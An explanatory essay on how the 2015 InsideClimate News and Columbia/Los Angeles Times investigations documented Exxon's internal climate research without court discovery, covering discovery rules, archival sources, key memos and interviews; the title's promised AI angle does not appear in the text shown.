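# The 2015 Exxon climate reporting as disclosure without court discovery, and what it suggests for AI developers

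## What was published in 2015, and what court discovery is

In the autumn of 2015 two teams of American journalists published histories of what the oil company Exxon, now ExxonMobil, had known about climate change. One team worked for InsideClimate News (ICN), a small nonprofit news site, and the other belonged to a reporting project at Columbia University's journalism school and published in the Los Angeles Times. Both teams mainly reported that from the late 1970s Exxon's own scientists studied the warming caused by burning fossil fuels, accepted that it was real and told the company's managers so. They also reported that from about the end of the 1980s the company publicly stressed doubt about that science and worked against laws to cut emissions.

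The internal-public gap is the difference between what a company's staff conclude and what the company tells the public. Reporters usually learn of such a gap from a court case. The reporters who investigated Exxon in 2015 had no lawsuit and no legal power to demand information. They read company papers in libraries and museums, obtained private files and talked to former employees.

### The two investigations

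Inside Climate News (ICN) began its project at a staff retreat in January 2015, when its publisher, David Sassoon, proposed finding out whether oil companies had followed climate science and what they had made of it. A few months earlier, Sassoon had met Daniel Ellsberg, who leaked the Pentagon Papers in 1971 and was urging journalists to look for whistleblowers on climate denial. In ICN's *How We Got the Exxon Story*, the reporter Neela Banerjee recalls that the idea "landed with a thud" among the staff, because the industry was so large and there might be nothing to find.

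For some months the reporters looked at Exxon, Shell, BP, Chevron, the coal company Peabody and the American Petroleum Institute, the oil industry's trade association. Two findings narrowed the search to Exxon. Michael MacCracken, a scientist who had helped run federal climate research, told them that Exxon's scientists had worked with the government on it as far back as the early 1980s. Banerjee searched the transcript of a 1980 congressional hearing for the names of oil companies and found that an Exxon employee had helped draft a report attached to it.

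Banerjee, Lisa Song and David Hasemyer published the first article on 16 September 2015, and the second followed the next day. Both are on The Pulitzer Prizes' *Finalist* page. Breslow (2015), in *Investigation Finds Exxon Ignored Its Own Early Climate Change Warnings*, reported the findings on the first day for the public television series Frontline, which had made a short video with ICN. A fourth reporter, John H. Cushman Jr., wrote or co-wrote several later parts. ICN's entry for a journalism prize, Online Journalism Awards' *Exxon* (2016), says the series had nine parts and 21,000 words, and took eight months and half of ICN's staff. In *Exxon*, Banerjee, Song and colleagues (2015) wrote in summary that the company "conducted cutting-edge climate research and then worked at the forefront of climate denial".

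Columbia's project began with Steve Coll, the dean of the journalism school, who had written a 700-page book about ExxonMobil. According to NPR, Coll got a tip to look at the company's research into what climate change would mean for its business, and passed it on to the school's reporters. They were recent graduates on a fellowship under Susanne Rust, an investigative reporter. Rust told The Diane Rehm Show (2015), a public radio programme, that the project took four fellows from about 60 applicants. One fellow found through Google that ExxonMobil had an archive at the University of Texas at Austin. Another came across the papers of Imperial Oil, Exxon's Canadian subsidiary, in Calgary. Columbia Magazine's *What Exxon Knew* credits eight people in all.

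The team published two articles in the Los Angeles Times that October, with dates and by-lines listed in Muckraker Farm's *Exxon* (2015). *What Exxon knew about the Earth's melting Arctic*, by Sara Jerving, Katie Jennings, Masako Melissa Hirsch and Rust, appeared on 9 October and covered how the company planned for warming in its northern operations. *How Exxon went from leader to skeptic on climate change research*, by Jennings, Dino Grandoni and Rust, appeared on 23 October and covered the change in the company's public position.

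ICN called the Columbia team "completely independent" and took its articles as corroboration. That seems right about the reporters, but the two teams' evidence and some of their funding overlapped. Both used the Texas archive, and the Los Angeles Times noted in its second article that ICN had already reported on some of the same documents. Leaders of the Rockefeller Family Fund, which supported the Columbia project, wrote in The New York Review of Books that their fund had also made grants to ICN and that the Rockefeller Brothers Fund was one of ICN's most significant funders, though they had not known that ICN was doing similar work. Where both teams relied on the same Texas memo, their articles count as one piece of evidence. The Columbia investigation adds most where it used papers that ICN did not have, especially those in Calgary.

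Exxon rejected the charge. Its spokesman Richard D. Keil told ICN that its scientists' conclusions had always been "solidly within the mainstream". Another spokesman, Alan Jeffers, said on The Diane Rehm Show that the company had hidden nothing, since many of the documents came from its own public archives. He added that the groups Exxon had funded opposed the Kyoto Protocol, the 1997 climate treaty, on economic grounds and were not in the business of denying science. Only this last reply directly addressed the accusation, which was about the company's later public statements rather than the quality of its scientists' work.

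Two other organisations come up throughout the story: Imperial Oil, of which Exxon Mobil owns about 70%, and the Global Climate Coalition, an alliance of companies and trade associations that opposed mandatory cuts in carbon emissions. According to *Advocating inaction* (Brulle, 2022), the coalition began in June 1989 as a project of the National Association of Manufacturers and disbanded in January 2002.

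The two teams disagreed about Exxon's part in the coalition. ICN reported that Exxon "helped to found and lead" it, while the Los Angeles Times reported that Exxon joined in 1992. The Climate Investigations Center, a research group that collects documents on the subject, lists Shell, Texaco and Amoco among the founding oil companies, but not Exxon. The disagreement may partly reflect the American Petroleum Institute's role as a founding member, which Brulle notes gave all the major oil companies a voice from the beginning. Brulle examined press reports, tax filings, congressional testimony, interviews and the manufacturers' own archive, but could not determine who held power inside the coalition. Brulle concluded that learning more would require broader archival research or legal discovery.

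### Discovery, step by step

Discovery is the stage of a lawsuit in which each side can force the other to hand over documents and answer questions under oath. Internal papers like Exxon's usually become public this way. The tobacco companies' files on smoking, the standard comparison, came out because the people and states suing the companies forced them to produce the files. The Exxon reporters could do without discovery partly because, as Banerjee said on the radio programme, Exxon, unlike the tobacco companies, did not suppress its research at the time it was done.

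The steps below are those of the US federal courts, and most states have modelled their rules on the federal ones.

A lawsuit begins with a complaint. The plaintiff, the party who sues, uses it to describe the harm, explain how the defendant caused it and ask for a remedy, such as money or an order to stop (U.S. Courts, *Civil Cases*). The plaintiff has not yet seen the defendant's files, so must rely on what is already public or what insiders have revealed.

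The defendant generally has 21 days to answer the complaint or file a motion to dismiss, which asks the court to end the case because the complaint is legally insufficient. A U.S. Courts guide for journalists lists the usual arguments: the court has no authority over the defendant, the plaintiff cannot show an injury connected to the matter, or the complaint describes nothing that the law recognises as a claim. Judges usually decide such motions before discovery begins, so a plaintiff whose case is dismissed usually gets no documents from the defendant.

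If the case survives, the parties meet and draw up a discovery plan. University of Iowa's *Title V. Disclosures and Discovery (Rules 26-37)* contains the rules that then apply. Each side must hand over or describe the documents it may use to support its own case, without waiting for a request. It generally has to hand over documents that hurt its case only if the other side asks for them.

The document request is the part of discovery that matters most to a historian or a reporter. A party may ask for any material that is relevant to a claim or defence and proportional to the needs of the case, even if it would not be admissible at trial. This includes emails and other electronic files, unless they would cost too much to retrieve. A lawyer must sign each response, and a judge can penalise a lawyer who signs improperly. A company that learns it has left out something material must supply it.

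None of this applies to an archive, meaning company records held in a library, museum or university collection open to researchers. Researchers see only what the company chose to deposit, whereas a plaintiff can name a subject and make the company search for documents about it. But the plaintiff can only demand documents relevant to the case. Someone suing over what Exxon told its investors can't demand papers that matter only to the history of climate science, though a reporter is free to pursue them.

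Each side can also send the other written questions, called interrogatories, and take depositions. In a deposition, a witness answers questions under oath before trial, and a court reporter transcribes the session word for word. Unlike a person asked for an interview, the witness cannot simply decline. ICN wrote that many of the people in Exxon's early climate research were dead or very ill, and that others did not want to talk. Depositions would have helped only with the last group.

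Once discovery begins, the company can withhold documents on two main grounds. The first is privilege, which covers certain confidential communications, chiefly those in which a client seeks or receives legal advice. The second covers papers that a party or its lawyers prepared for the lawsuit. A party that withholds a document on either ground must say so and describe it well enough for the other side to judge the claim, without revealing its contents. The plaintiff therefore at least learns that the document exists, while someone reading an archive gets no such notice of what is missing.

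The second defence is a protective order, by which a court limits what a party must hand over or keeps what it does hand over from the public. A judge can grant one for good cause, such as protecting a trade secret "or other confidential research, development, or commercial information". That phrase is broad enough to cover much of what an industrial laboratory writes down.

### Why discovered documents often stay secret

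Handing a document to an opponent in a lawsuit does not make it public. The federal rule on filing, which Justia prints in full, bars the parties from filing depositions, document requests or the responses to them with the court until someone uses them in the proceeding or the judge orders them filed. Until then, reporters cannot find them in the court file. Journalists also have no right to attend depositions. The Reporters Committee for Freedom of the Press' *B. Pre-trial proceedings* quotes the Supreme Court's view that depositions "are not public components of a civil trial".

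The U.S. Supreme Court explained the purpose of discovery in *Seattle Times Co. v. Rhinehart* (1984). Keith Rhinehart, the leader of a small religious group in Washington state, sued two newspapers for defamation over 11 articles and claimed that the group had lost members and donations. To defend themselves, the newspapers asked for the names of members and donors. The trial court ordered the group to hand over donors' names and some membership information, but barred the newspapers from publishing any of it or using it outside the lawsuit. The newspapers argued that this violated the First Amendment. The Supreme Court unanimously ruled against them, reasoning that discovery exists so that parties can prepare for trial and that a party has no constitutional right to spread information obtained that way.

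The order covered only what the newspapers learned through discovery, and they remained free to publish the same facts if they got them elsewhere. A lawyer who receives a memo from the company under a protective order may have to keep it confidential, even though a reporter who finds an identical copy in a university library can print it the same day.

Discovered documents become public mainly when someone uses them in court, either in a motion or as an exhibit at trial. At least 30 days before trial, unless the judge sets another date, each side must file a list of the exhibits it expects to offer. But according to U.S. Courts, the overwhelming majority of cases end before trial, through a judge's ruling or a settlement. After many settlements, some of the evidence remains unavailable to the public.

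The public may not get prompt access even to material used in court. The D.C. Circuit's *In Re the Reporters Committee for Freedom of the Press* (1985) concerned documents and testimony from Mobil, the oil company that later merged with Exxon. The parties to a lawsuit had already used this material in court, but the trial judge delayed public access until after the trial and judgment.

### Subpoenas from attorneys general and Congress

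Compelled documents are those a company produced because a court, prosecutor or legislature required it, and they don't always come from lawsuits. A subpoena is a legal order to produce documents or testimony, and some officials can issue one before any lawsuit exists. A state attorney general, the state's chief legal officer, can use one to find out whether there is a case to bring. The investigator then sees the documents before deciding whether to write a complaint, whereas in a private lawsuit the complaint comes first. New York's attorney general sent Exxon such a subpoena within weeks of the ICN series.

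Massachusetts used a civil investigative demand, which a state attorney general can use to demand documents before filing a lawsuit and which is similar in effect to a subpoena. The National Association of Attorneys General uses the two terms interchangeably in its summary of the case. A company can challenge such a demand in court. Exxon did so instead of complying, according to the Massachusetts Attorney General's Office, and argued among other things that the state had no jurisdiction over it. An investigator who obtains the documents has no general duty to publish them.

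Congressional committees can also issue subpoenas. A committee can do so on any subject on which Congress could legislate, even without a lawsuit or suspicion of a crime, and its members can publish what they collect. In 2022, for example, House Oversight Committee Democrats released a file that included private emails from October 2015 about the Los Angeles Times articles. What a committee asks for and how much of it the public sees depend on which party holds the majority.

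Rust expected little from the Texas project because she assumed several lawyers had probably looked through the material before it reached the archive. The fellows still found enough for two long articles, but her worry was reasonable. It raises the question of what the 2015 reporting missed that people with the power to compel documents could get. Another question is whether reporting based on archives, private files and former employees, without court powers, could also work on the companies that now develop artificial intelligence.

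## Evidence from corporate archives and private files

InsideClimate News (ICN) got its papers differently from the other team, relying on people who had kept files. Its reporters had no digital trail to follow, so they went from one trusted source to the next until they had hundreds of internal Exxon documents, according to ICN's entry for the Online Journalism Awards. These included previously unpublished memos from the 1970s and 1980s. ICN posted 39 internal documents online with its sources' permission. The reporters also searched public archives, including the one in Texas, to compare what Exxon's staff had written with what the company told the public.

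The Columbia team relied on documents held in archives. Its fellows went through hundreds of them in the Texas archive and in the Imperial Oil collection, which was then at Calgary's Glenbow Museum. Anyone who doubts their account can request the same files, and other researchers have since done so in Calgary. Outsiders can't check ICN's search this way because most of the material its sources provided remains unpublished.

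The papers are almost certainly genuine. ICN wrote in its prize entry that Exxon had never questioned their authenticity, and the company's lawyers later relied on them. In December 2020, *Affidavit of Justin Anderson* presented seven of the documents to a Massachusetts court in support of Exxon's motion to dismiss. Anderson had downloaded five from ICN's website and two from Exxon's. The two sides disagreed about what the papers meant, and the caveats in the papers matter a good deal to that dispute.

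### The main documents

The earliest of the well-known papers concerns a briefing to executives by James Black, a scientific adviser at Exxon Research and Engineering. Two Inside Climate News pages differ on the briefing's date and audience. *James F. Black*, a short biography, gives 1977 and the management committee, while *The Impact of 'Exxon Knew' Smoking-Gun Documents Endures* gives 1978 and the board of directors.

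In the cover letter to *The Greenhouse Effect*, dated 6 June 1978, Black (1978) told F. G. Turpin, a vice-president of the research company, about a talk Black had given to the Exxon Corporation management committee "last July", which means July 1977. Black had used only slides. In May 1978 Black gave an updated version to another internal group, and then dictated a text because people who had missed the first talk wanted one.

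There is no text of what Exxon's top executives heard in 1977. The surviving text dates from ten months later, and some of it must have been added after the briefing. In its best-known line, Black wrote that mankind had five to ten years before it might need to make hard decisions about energy. He credited that estimate to a scientific workshop held in Austria in February 1978, seven months after the executives' briefing.

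Black said the information came from recent literature and talks with leading researchers, and presented no Exxon research. Black reported that scientific opinion "overwhelmingly" favoured fossil fuels as the cause of rising carbon dioxide. Doubling the gas would warm most of the earth by about 2 to 3°C and the poles by two or three times as much. Black expected the concentration to reach about twice its natural level around 2075, assuming fuel use close to what Exxon's own planners forecast. The corn and wheat belts of the United States might shift north into Canada.

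Black's caveats fill several pages. Some biologists blamed the clearing of forests for part or all of the increase in carbon dioxide. Climate models left out changes in cloud cover and treated the oceans crudely, and the meteorologist Edward Lorenz had questioned whether climate was predictable at all. Black noted that better knowledge might make the predictions worse. He also reported the conclusion of the workshop in Austria that it was too early to limit fossil fuels but that nobody should encourage their use.

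Exxon then funded its own research. In December 1978, the director of the company's government research laboratories proposed a set of "highly visible programs" that would use tankers and drilling ships to measure how fast the ocean takes up carbon dioxide (Cooper, 1978). The tanker part ran from 1979 to 1982. Exxon hired Edward Garvey, a young chemical engineer, to help set it up. According to his *Written Statement to the Congressional Oversight Committee* (Garvey, 2019), the company fitted out a supertanker, the Esso Atlantic, to sample air and surface water on its run between the Gulf of Mexico and the Persian Gulf. At the peak, the company spent more than $900,000 a year.

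Garvey attached slides from the Texas archive. He and Henry Shaw, a senior Exxon scientist, had prepared them with two Columbia geochemists in March 1979 for a federal official whose agency they hoped would join the project. The agency declined. The slides give Exxon's reasons for taking part. The company wanted to assess how the greenhouse effect might affect its business, lower the risk of badly informed government policy, and improve its image. It also wanted a team that could "credibly carry bad news, if any, to the corporation".

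In 2015, Exxon said the tanker study had nothing to do with carbon dioxide emissions, according to the short film that ICN made with Frontline. But the first of these slides gives the study's goal as helping to determine "the likelihood of a global greenhouse effect". The whole purpose was to find out where the carbon dioxide from burning fuel ends up, although one could defend Exxon's statement on the narrow ground that the instruments measured gas in the sea and air, not emissions at their source. The slide is plainly better evidence of the study's purpose than the company's statement.

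The tanker project is weaker evidence of what Exxon knew. The company ended it abruptly when the oil market collapsed, before anyone had fully processed the data. The team had published one paper, on the equipment. Columbia's scientists used the measurements in later work on the carbon cycle. The project is evidence that Exxon took the question seriously enough to spend money on it, but not that the company had found an answer.

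By 1982 the company had a fuller view of the science. On 12 November 1982, M. B. Glaser, who managed environmental affairs programmes at Exxon's research company, sent 15 named colleagues a briefing titled *CO2 "Greenhouse" Effect* (Glaser, 1982). Glaser attached a two-page summary and a long technical review by the company's planning division, and wrote that the material had already gone widely to Exxon management. Staff could use it when talking to outsiders but were not to give them the document.

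The planners expected atmospheric carbon dioxide to double around 2090 and to warm the earth by roughly 1.3 to 3.1°C. They wrote that preventing this would require "major reductions in fossil fuel combustion". They discussed "potentially catastrophic events", such as the melting of the Antarctic ice sheet, which could raise the sea by about five metres and flood much of the US east coast. But they saw no unambiguous evidence that the earth was warming yet, expected none before 1995, and thought serious problems were unlikely before the late twenty-first century. They called it premature to make big changes in energy use, given the harm to the world's economies.

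Both sides have quoted selectively from this primer and similar memos. Anderson's affidavit lists caveats that lawyers for Massachusetts had left out, and one of its complaints is serious. The state had told the court that Exxon described the effects of warming as akin to nuclear holocaust or world famine. In the 1980 memo it cited, Shaw and a colleague had reported a scientific workshop's view that the problem was "not as significant to mankind as a nuclear holocaust or world famine". Anderson was also selective, and had no reason to draw the judge's attention to the Antarctic ice sheet.

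The papers from the end of the decade come from a different part of the company. In August 1988, after a summer of heat and drought had put global warming on front pages, the public affairs manager Joseph Carlson drafted a memo setting out an "Exxon Position". The Climate Files page *1988 Exxon Memo on the Greenhouse Effect* summarises it; the site is linked to the Climate Investigations Center. Carlson thought the greenhouse effect might become one of the most significant environmental issues of the 1990s and accepted that the main gases came from fossil fuels, but thought the models too unreliable to predict the results. He concluded that the company should "emphasize the uncertainty". The Columbia team found the draft in the Texas archive. On its own, it would prove only what one manager recommended.

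The board presentation of 22 February 1989, also from Texas, makes the draft more important. In *Potential Enhanced Greenhouse Effects* (Levine 1989), Duane Levine, Exxon's manager of science and strategy development, explained the science to the company's directors at length. He told them that the natural greenhouse effect was real, and that atmospheric carbon dioxide had risen by 28% since the nineteenth century and would double sometime between 2030 and 2100. Models predicted a warming of 1.5 to 4.5°C, but Levine said nobody knew how to judge the true uncertainty in those numbers. The temperature record so far showed only slight warming, "not enough to confirm enhanced greenhouse".

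According to the Los Angeles Times, Levine then compared the hot summer of 1988 to the discovery of the ozone hole, which had turned the public against the chemicals that caused it. Levine reportedly said Exxon should slow the momentum by telling people that more science was needed before regulation and by stressing the cost of cutting carbon dioxide. Exxon later disputed how the newspaper quoted this presentation.

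Levine's talk complicates the simple account that Exxon knew one thing and said another, because the directors heard in private that the science was uncertain, and the company later told the public the same. It also complicates a simple defence of Exxon, because Levine recommended emphasising doubt as a way to hold off regulation. In a company newsletter that year, Exxon's in-house climate scientist, Brian Flannery, wrote that there was uncertainty but that science nonetheless supported the idea of "a serious potential threat to climate" (Climate Files, *1989 Exxon Mobil article on "Greenhouse Science"*).

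Researchers and planners wrote the early papers, and public affairs and strategy staff wrote the later ones, which explains part of the company's apparent change of mind. But the two groups were in touch. The distribution list of the 1982 primer includes a "D. G. Levine", presumably the same person who briefed the board in 1989.

### The Arctic article

The Columbia team's first article, which also ran in the Los Angeles Times as *What Exxon knew about global warming's impact on the Arctic*, shows how reporters can build a case from archives and how little of that case needs to be secret.

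In 1990, a shareholder asked Exxon's board for a plan to reduce carbon dioxide emissions from the company's plants. The board declined, replying that it had studied the issue and that "the facts today and the projection of future effects are very unclear".

Ken Croasdale, the senior ice researcher at Imperial Oil, led a team in Calgary that studied from 1986 to 1992 how warming would affect the company's Arctic business. The team reported to Exxon's offices in Houston and New Jersey. It used climate models from two public bodies, the Canadian Climate Centre and NASA's Goddard Institute for Space Studies, along with a report by Canada's environment agency, and did no climate modelling of its own.

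The models projected that carbon dioxide would double by 2050. The team used this projection to estimate changes in the ice on the Beaufort Sea, off Canada's north coast, where Imperial had been drilling exploratory wells since the early 1970s. Drillers there could work only in open water, which lasted about two months a year. The team estimated that doubled carbon dioxide would extend the season to three months and possibly five. A longer season would allow more work on each expensive trip north, and in 1992 Croasdale estimated that it could cut the cost of exploratory drilling and construction by 30 to 50%.

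Warming could also raise costs. Higher seas and bigger waves could damage platforms and artificial islands, and thawing ground could buckle under buildings and pipelines. Imperial hired the geographer Stephen Lonergan to assess its installations along the Mackenzie River, including a 540-mile pipeline, and he warned of sizeable repair costs. Lonergan recalled that people were most shocked that the temperature might rise above freezing on almost any day of the year. Derick Nixon, an engineer on Croasdale's team, calculated that the ground at the oil town of Norman Wells could settle significantly, since nobody had designed the recent buildings there for a warmer climate.

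The newspaper called the forecast of a longer season "spot on", which slightly overstates the evidence it gave. A scientist at the National Snow and Ice Data Center told the reporters that the Beaufort's open-water season had grown significantly, but the article's only figure, 79 extra days since 1979, is for the neighboring Chukchi Sea.

Much of this material was public at the time. Most of the striking quotations come from two talks Croasdale gave, one at an engineering conference in 1991 and one to academics and government researchers in 1992. Nixon presented a paper at a Canadian conference in 1991, based on spare-time work that Imperial had not commissioned. In 1984, Exxon's modellers had published their finding that warming would be greatest near the poles. The board's answer to the shareholder was also public.

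The reporters added internal evidence from Lonergan's report for Imperial and from the recollections of Lonergan, Croasdale and Flannery in interviews. They also used papers from the Calgary archive, but the article doesn't link specific claims to specific papers. According to Climate Files' *Introduction to the Imperial Oil Archival Document Collection*, the newspaper did not publish the Imperial documents it used. Readers had to trust the newspaper's account of them until other researchers posted papers from the same boxes.

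The article's force comes from comparing two things that nobody had compared before. A patient reader with a good engineering library might have been able to do a fair part of that comparison.

Jeffers, the Exxon spokesman, responded to the contradiction by saying that the company's researchers had considered a wide range of scenarios and that warming was just one. This has some merit, since a company can prepare for an outcome it thinks unlikely. Croasdale, the ice researcher, agreed with the board that the science was still too uncertain to base investments on the projections. He later complained about the article. The reporters did not find a decision that Exxon made because of the research. The company declined to say what it had done about its scientists' warnings, and Flannery described the upkeep of its Arctic buildings and pipelines as largely routine maintenance.

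Exxon and its subsidiary Imperial still responded to uncertainty inconsistently. Exxon's board treated uncertain projections as grounds for doing nothing about emissions, while Imperial considered the same kind of projection good enough for studying its pipelines and platforms. Croasdale told the engineers in 1991 that any major project lasting 30 or 40 years would need to assess warming. The conflict is sharper in 1999, when Lee Raymond, Exxon's chief executive, told the annual meeting that forecasts of future climate rested on "completely unproven climate models". But Croasdale had left Imperial seven years earlier, and the article has no internal paper from 1999 to compare with Raymond's remark.

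### Who chose what survived

Someone handled every document in the 2015 Exxon reporting before a reporter saw it. Some records survived and reached readers while others did not, and this selection worked differently for each set of documents.

Exxon chose which files to send to Texas, and vetting them, as Rust had assumed it did, would make the company look better than it was. Yet the files included the 1988 draft and the 1989 presentation. Perhaps nobody checked, or whoever did saw nothing wrong with them, since advising a company to stress scientific uncertainty may have looked like ordinary public affairs work. The two documents are stronger evidence because Exxon itself sent them. It can hardly complain that an opponent picked them out of its files, though it can object to how people quote them.

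The papers published by InsideClimate News (ICN) are not a random sample of what Exxon's staff wrote. People keep papers about work they are proud of, and those who save a box of memos for thirty years are more likely to be scientists than lobbyists. That would explain why ICN's collection has so much on Exxon's tanker research and climate models. The sources also decided which papers ICN could print, and the reporters presumably chose among them. Later researchers have counted claims across the published documents, but those counts can't show how common the claims were in everything the staff wrote.

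A bigger gap in the evidence is that the memos ICN obtained date from the 1970s and 1980s, while the public statements that got Exxon into trouble come mostly from the 1990s and after. In 1997 Raymond told an oil congress in Beijing that many people believed global warming was "a rock-solid certainty", and added, "But it's not". To show that he knew better, one would want to see the documents he had in 1997. With the 1982 primer and the 1989 presentation, the reporters could show that the company had once had the knowledge, but readers had to infer that its leaders still had it and still believed it.

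Nearly all the main documents were also written by staff for managers or by the company for an outside body, and none records what the audience thought. There are no minutes from the management committee after Black's slides or from the board after Levine's. The Los Angeles Times tried to contact the six surviving members of the 1989 board, but one declined to comment and the newspaper could not reach the other five.

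The missing papers might include a blunter instruction to mislead the public, which would strengthen the case against Exxon, or a sincere argument among executives that the models were wrong, which would weaken it. The reporters did not have access to at least one important paper, a 1988 memo by the research executive Frank Sprow, which became public only after the company was legally compelled to produce it.

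### Were the papers concealed?

In January 2020 an industry column, BOE Report's *No, Imperial Oil isn't hiding important climate documents*, defended Imperial as Jeffers had defended Exxon. It argued that the papers had been open for years, first at the Glenbow and then at the University of Calgary, and that campaigners had visited the collection several times before announcing their discoveries. The column is partisan and careless in places (it refers to 300 pages where the publishers claim more than 300 documents), but it is right on the main point. Even The Intercept's critical article, *Imperial Oil, Canada's Exxon Subsidiary, Ignored Its Own Climate Change Research*, gives 2006 as the year the archive became available.

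It would therefore be wrong to call the Calgary papers concealed in 2015, but this defence is weaker for earlier years. In April 1991 an Imperial discussion paper referred to an "emerging scientific consensus". In 1998 Imperial's chief executive, Robert Peterson, wrote in the company magazine that there was "absolutely no agreement among climatologists" on whether the planet was getting warmer. Readers of the magazine could not have compared the two in Calgary, because the archive would not be available for another eight years.

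The documents support Banerjee's remark that Exxon did not suppress the science itself. Black drew on journals that any university library would have had. In September 1982 Roger Cohen, who ran a theoretical laboratory at Exxon, wrote to a colleague that the company's modelling agreed with the scientific consensus and that there was an "ethical responsibility" to let the researchers publish it. Anderson's affidavit includes the letter and an attached schedule of conference talks and journal papers, which suggests that Exxon planned to publish the research rather than suppress it.

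"Concealed" is therefore the wrong word for most of what Exxon's scientists found, though it better fits the advice about what to tell the public. Exxon would not have published Levine's plan for holding back regulation, because publishing it would have defeated its purpose. The main charge, about Exxon's later public statements, doesn't depend on anything having been secret. ICN overstated the matter when it wrote in its prize entry that until its series appeared the public "couldn't see the truth about what Exxon really knew", since some of the evidence was already in the archive in Austin, though hardly anyone had looked there.

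### The Imperial papers released in 2019

Other people later went through the same boxes in the Calgary archive, which offers an unusual chance to see how much the first search missed. DeSmog, a website that investigates opposition to climate policy, sent researchers there in late 2015, soon after the Columbia team's visit. In 2019, DeSmog and the Climate Investigations Center put more than 300 Imperial documents online.

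The document count slightly overstates how much private material the collection contains. The collection includes Imperial's annual reports for every year from 1961 to 2015, 55 documents that the company had published itself, as well as brochures and magazine articles. Climate Files says it cannot tell how widely Imperial distributed some of the papers on climate policy, so a reader can't always know whether a given paper shows what Imperial thought in private or what it was telling the government.

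Still, a lot remained. On its first trip, DeSmog found a 1980 statement by Imperial's environmental protection coordinator that there was "no doubt" that fossil fuels and the loss of forests were adding to the carbon dioxide problem. It also found a 1970 company paper that listed carbon dioxide as a pollutant, though Peterson would write in 1998 that it was "not a pollutant".

The most valuable papers date from 1990 and 1991, when the Canadian government was preparing an environmental plan and Imperial had to respond. The Climate Investigations Center's *Overview of Imperial Oil Document Archive Published on ClimateFiles.com* describes several, including an inventory of the company's own emissions and studies of energy efficiency and burying carbon dioxide underground. Imperial also paid the consultants DRI/McGraw-Hill to compare possible taxes, and they found that only a carbon tax of $55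 per tonne of carbon dioxide would roughly stabilise Canada's emissions. Imperial had this estimate of what an effective policy would cost while it was warning the government that Canada should not act alone.

The Arctic article included none of this. It reported how the company planned for warming, which was the question the reporters had taken to Calgary. The later release supports their answer. In a 1991 paper on its research, Imperial stated that "the fate of sea ice in a warmed planet" would largely determine how it operated in the Arctic, and that models suggested the Beaufort Sea would stay open for longer. This is better evidence than most of what the newspaper printed, because the company was describing its own plans.

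The first search, by a few fellows working to a deadline, got its story right but understandably missed a second one about policy, which was arguably more important. This suggests that a reader learns very little from one visit to an archive about what else is in it. In its report on the release, The Intercept noted that nobody had ever examined the full collection.

The new papers from before 1990 contain surprisingly little about climate, although Exxon's American scientists were writing about it at length then. Much of the older material that made headlines in 2020 concerns other subjects. A confidential 1967 consultant's report, which warned that public opinion on pollution in the United States was "out of control", was about air and water pollution. A 1976 file on six Canadian pressure groups was about energy and social issues generally. Both documents help show how Imperial regarded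 its critics, but they are not evidence of what it knew about warming.

Imperial told The Intercept that the papers reflected conversations at the time about an evolving science. The Climate Investigations Center, which is much more critical of the company, could say only that Exxon gave up constructive work on climate policy some time between 1988 and 1993. More than 300 documents had not shown who made that decision, or whether anyone ever made it explicitly.

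## Evidence from former employees, and the dispute over how it was gathered

The reporters often could not tell from the documents alone who else had worked on a project, why Exxon had paid for it or whether managers had taken any notice, so both teams interviewed former employees. Exxon later accused the Columbia team of conducting its interviews dishonestly.

### From whistleblowers to retired scientists

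ICN started out looking for whistleblowers, as Ellsberg had urged. In *Daniel Ellsberg*, written soon after the series began, Sassoon recalled Ellsberg telling him over dinner that reporters should seek out whistleblowers inside energy companies instead of waiting for them to come forward. Eight years later, after Ellsberg's death, Sassoon remembered a broader suggestion in *How Daniel Ellsberg Opened the Door*, which was to find out what the oil companies knew and when they knew it. The later version fits the finished series suspiciously well, but Ellsberg's 2015 thank-you letter supports it. He wrote that he had been saying for a year that fossil fuel companies must have studied the effects of their product, as the tobacco companies had.

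Sassoon also recalled his staff objecting that everybody already knew the oil companies were lying, and asking what the reporting would prove. The objection was fair, but a false statement is a lie only if the speaker knows it is false, and few people outside Exxon could say what its managers had known.

In a 2016 interview with Daley for the Society of Environmental Journalists' magazine, Banerjee said the reporters first expected to find industry scientists who had been active in the 1990s. BP's scientists came to accept climate science in that decade and convinced their chief executive. The tip from MacCracken, the former federal scientist, moved the search back about a decade, towards people who had long since retired.

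In The Spark's *Exposing the oil giant 'working at the forefront of climate denial'*, a 2025 newsletter from the Bureau of Investigative Journalism, Banerjee said that conversations led to people, their names led to documents, and the documents led to more names. Even a dull internal memo is useful for this, because it usually lists its recipients. Glaser's 1982 primer went to 15 named colleagues, any of whom might still have been alive and willing to talk.

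The scientists ICN found did not quite fit Ellsberg's idea of people who tell secrets at personal risk, because they were mostly describing research that Exxon had been willing to publish. Any who also handed over internal memos took more risk, but much less than a current employee would have.

### What the interviews added

Banerjee was amazed at how much people remembered of projects from 35 years earlier, and put it down to how exciting they had found the work. Documents and other interviews then supported their recollections. If a reporter hands a retired chemist a memo and asks about it, the chemist may simply repeat its contents, but a recollection that comes first and later matches a document is separate evidence. Banerjee's description suggests that ICN often got the recollection first, though only the reporters know how often.

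The tanker project shows what interviews could add. The New York Review of Books points out that the recollections of scientists who had worked on the project, like the 1979 slides, contradicted Exxon's later account of its purpose. Exxon could have argued that its staff exaggerated the purpose in the slides to win over a federal agency. It would be harder to argue that the same people were still exaggerating decades later, when they had no grant to win.

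Banerjee also concluded from the interviews that the scientists thought Exxon was paying for the research to gain a say in government climate policy, and that they wanted the work to be rigorous for that reason. Shaw had made a similar case in a 1979 memo, urging Exxon to prepare to answer environmental groups with "reliable and credible data". The agreement makes both accounts more believable because the speakers had different incentives. Shaw was presumably trying to persuade managers and so had reason to stress what the company would gain, while retired scientists talking to a reporter had more reason to stress their ideals.

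The interviews, like the private files, probably overrepresented people who were proud of their work. Many other witnesses were dead, ill or unwilling to talk. Those who did talk were not under oath, so a source who slanted their account risked little more than embarrassment.

Earlier reporters and watchdog groups had already documented Exxon's turn to fighting regulation in the late 1980s. Banerjee acknowledged to Daley that ICN had not found out who made that decision, when or why, or how people inside the company had argued over it. Retired researchers could describe the science in detail, but most of them had probably not been present when the decision was made.

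### Exxon's complaint to Columbia

On 20 November 2015 Kenneth Cohen, Exxon's vice-president for public and government affairs, sent Columbia's president, Lee Bollinger, a six-page complaint about the two Los Angeles Times articles. Schor and Gold (2015) reported in Politico ten days later that Cohen had also sent a copy to the university's trustees. Bollinger asked Steve Coll, the journalism dean, to reply, and Coll sent a six-page response on 1 December. Inside Climate News' *Columbia Dean Issues Forceful Defense Against Exxon's Misconduct Allegations* (2015) describes both letters. ICN was not neutral, because Cohen had accused it too, but other news organisations quoted enough of the letters to confirm the main points.

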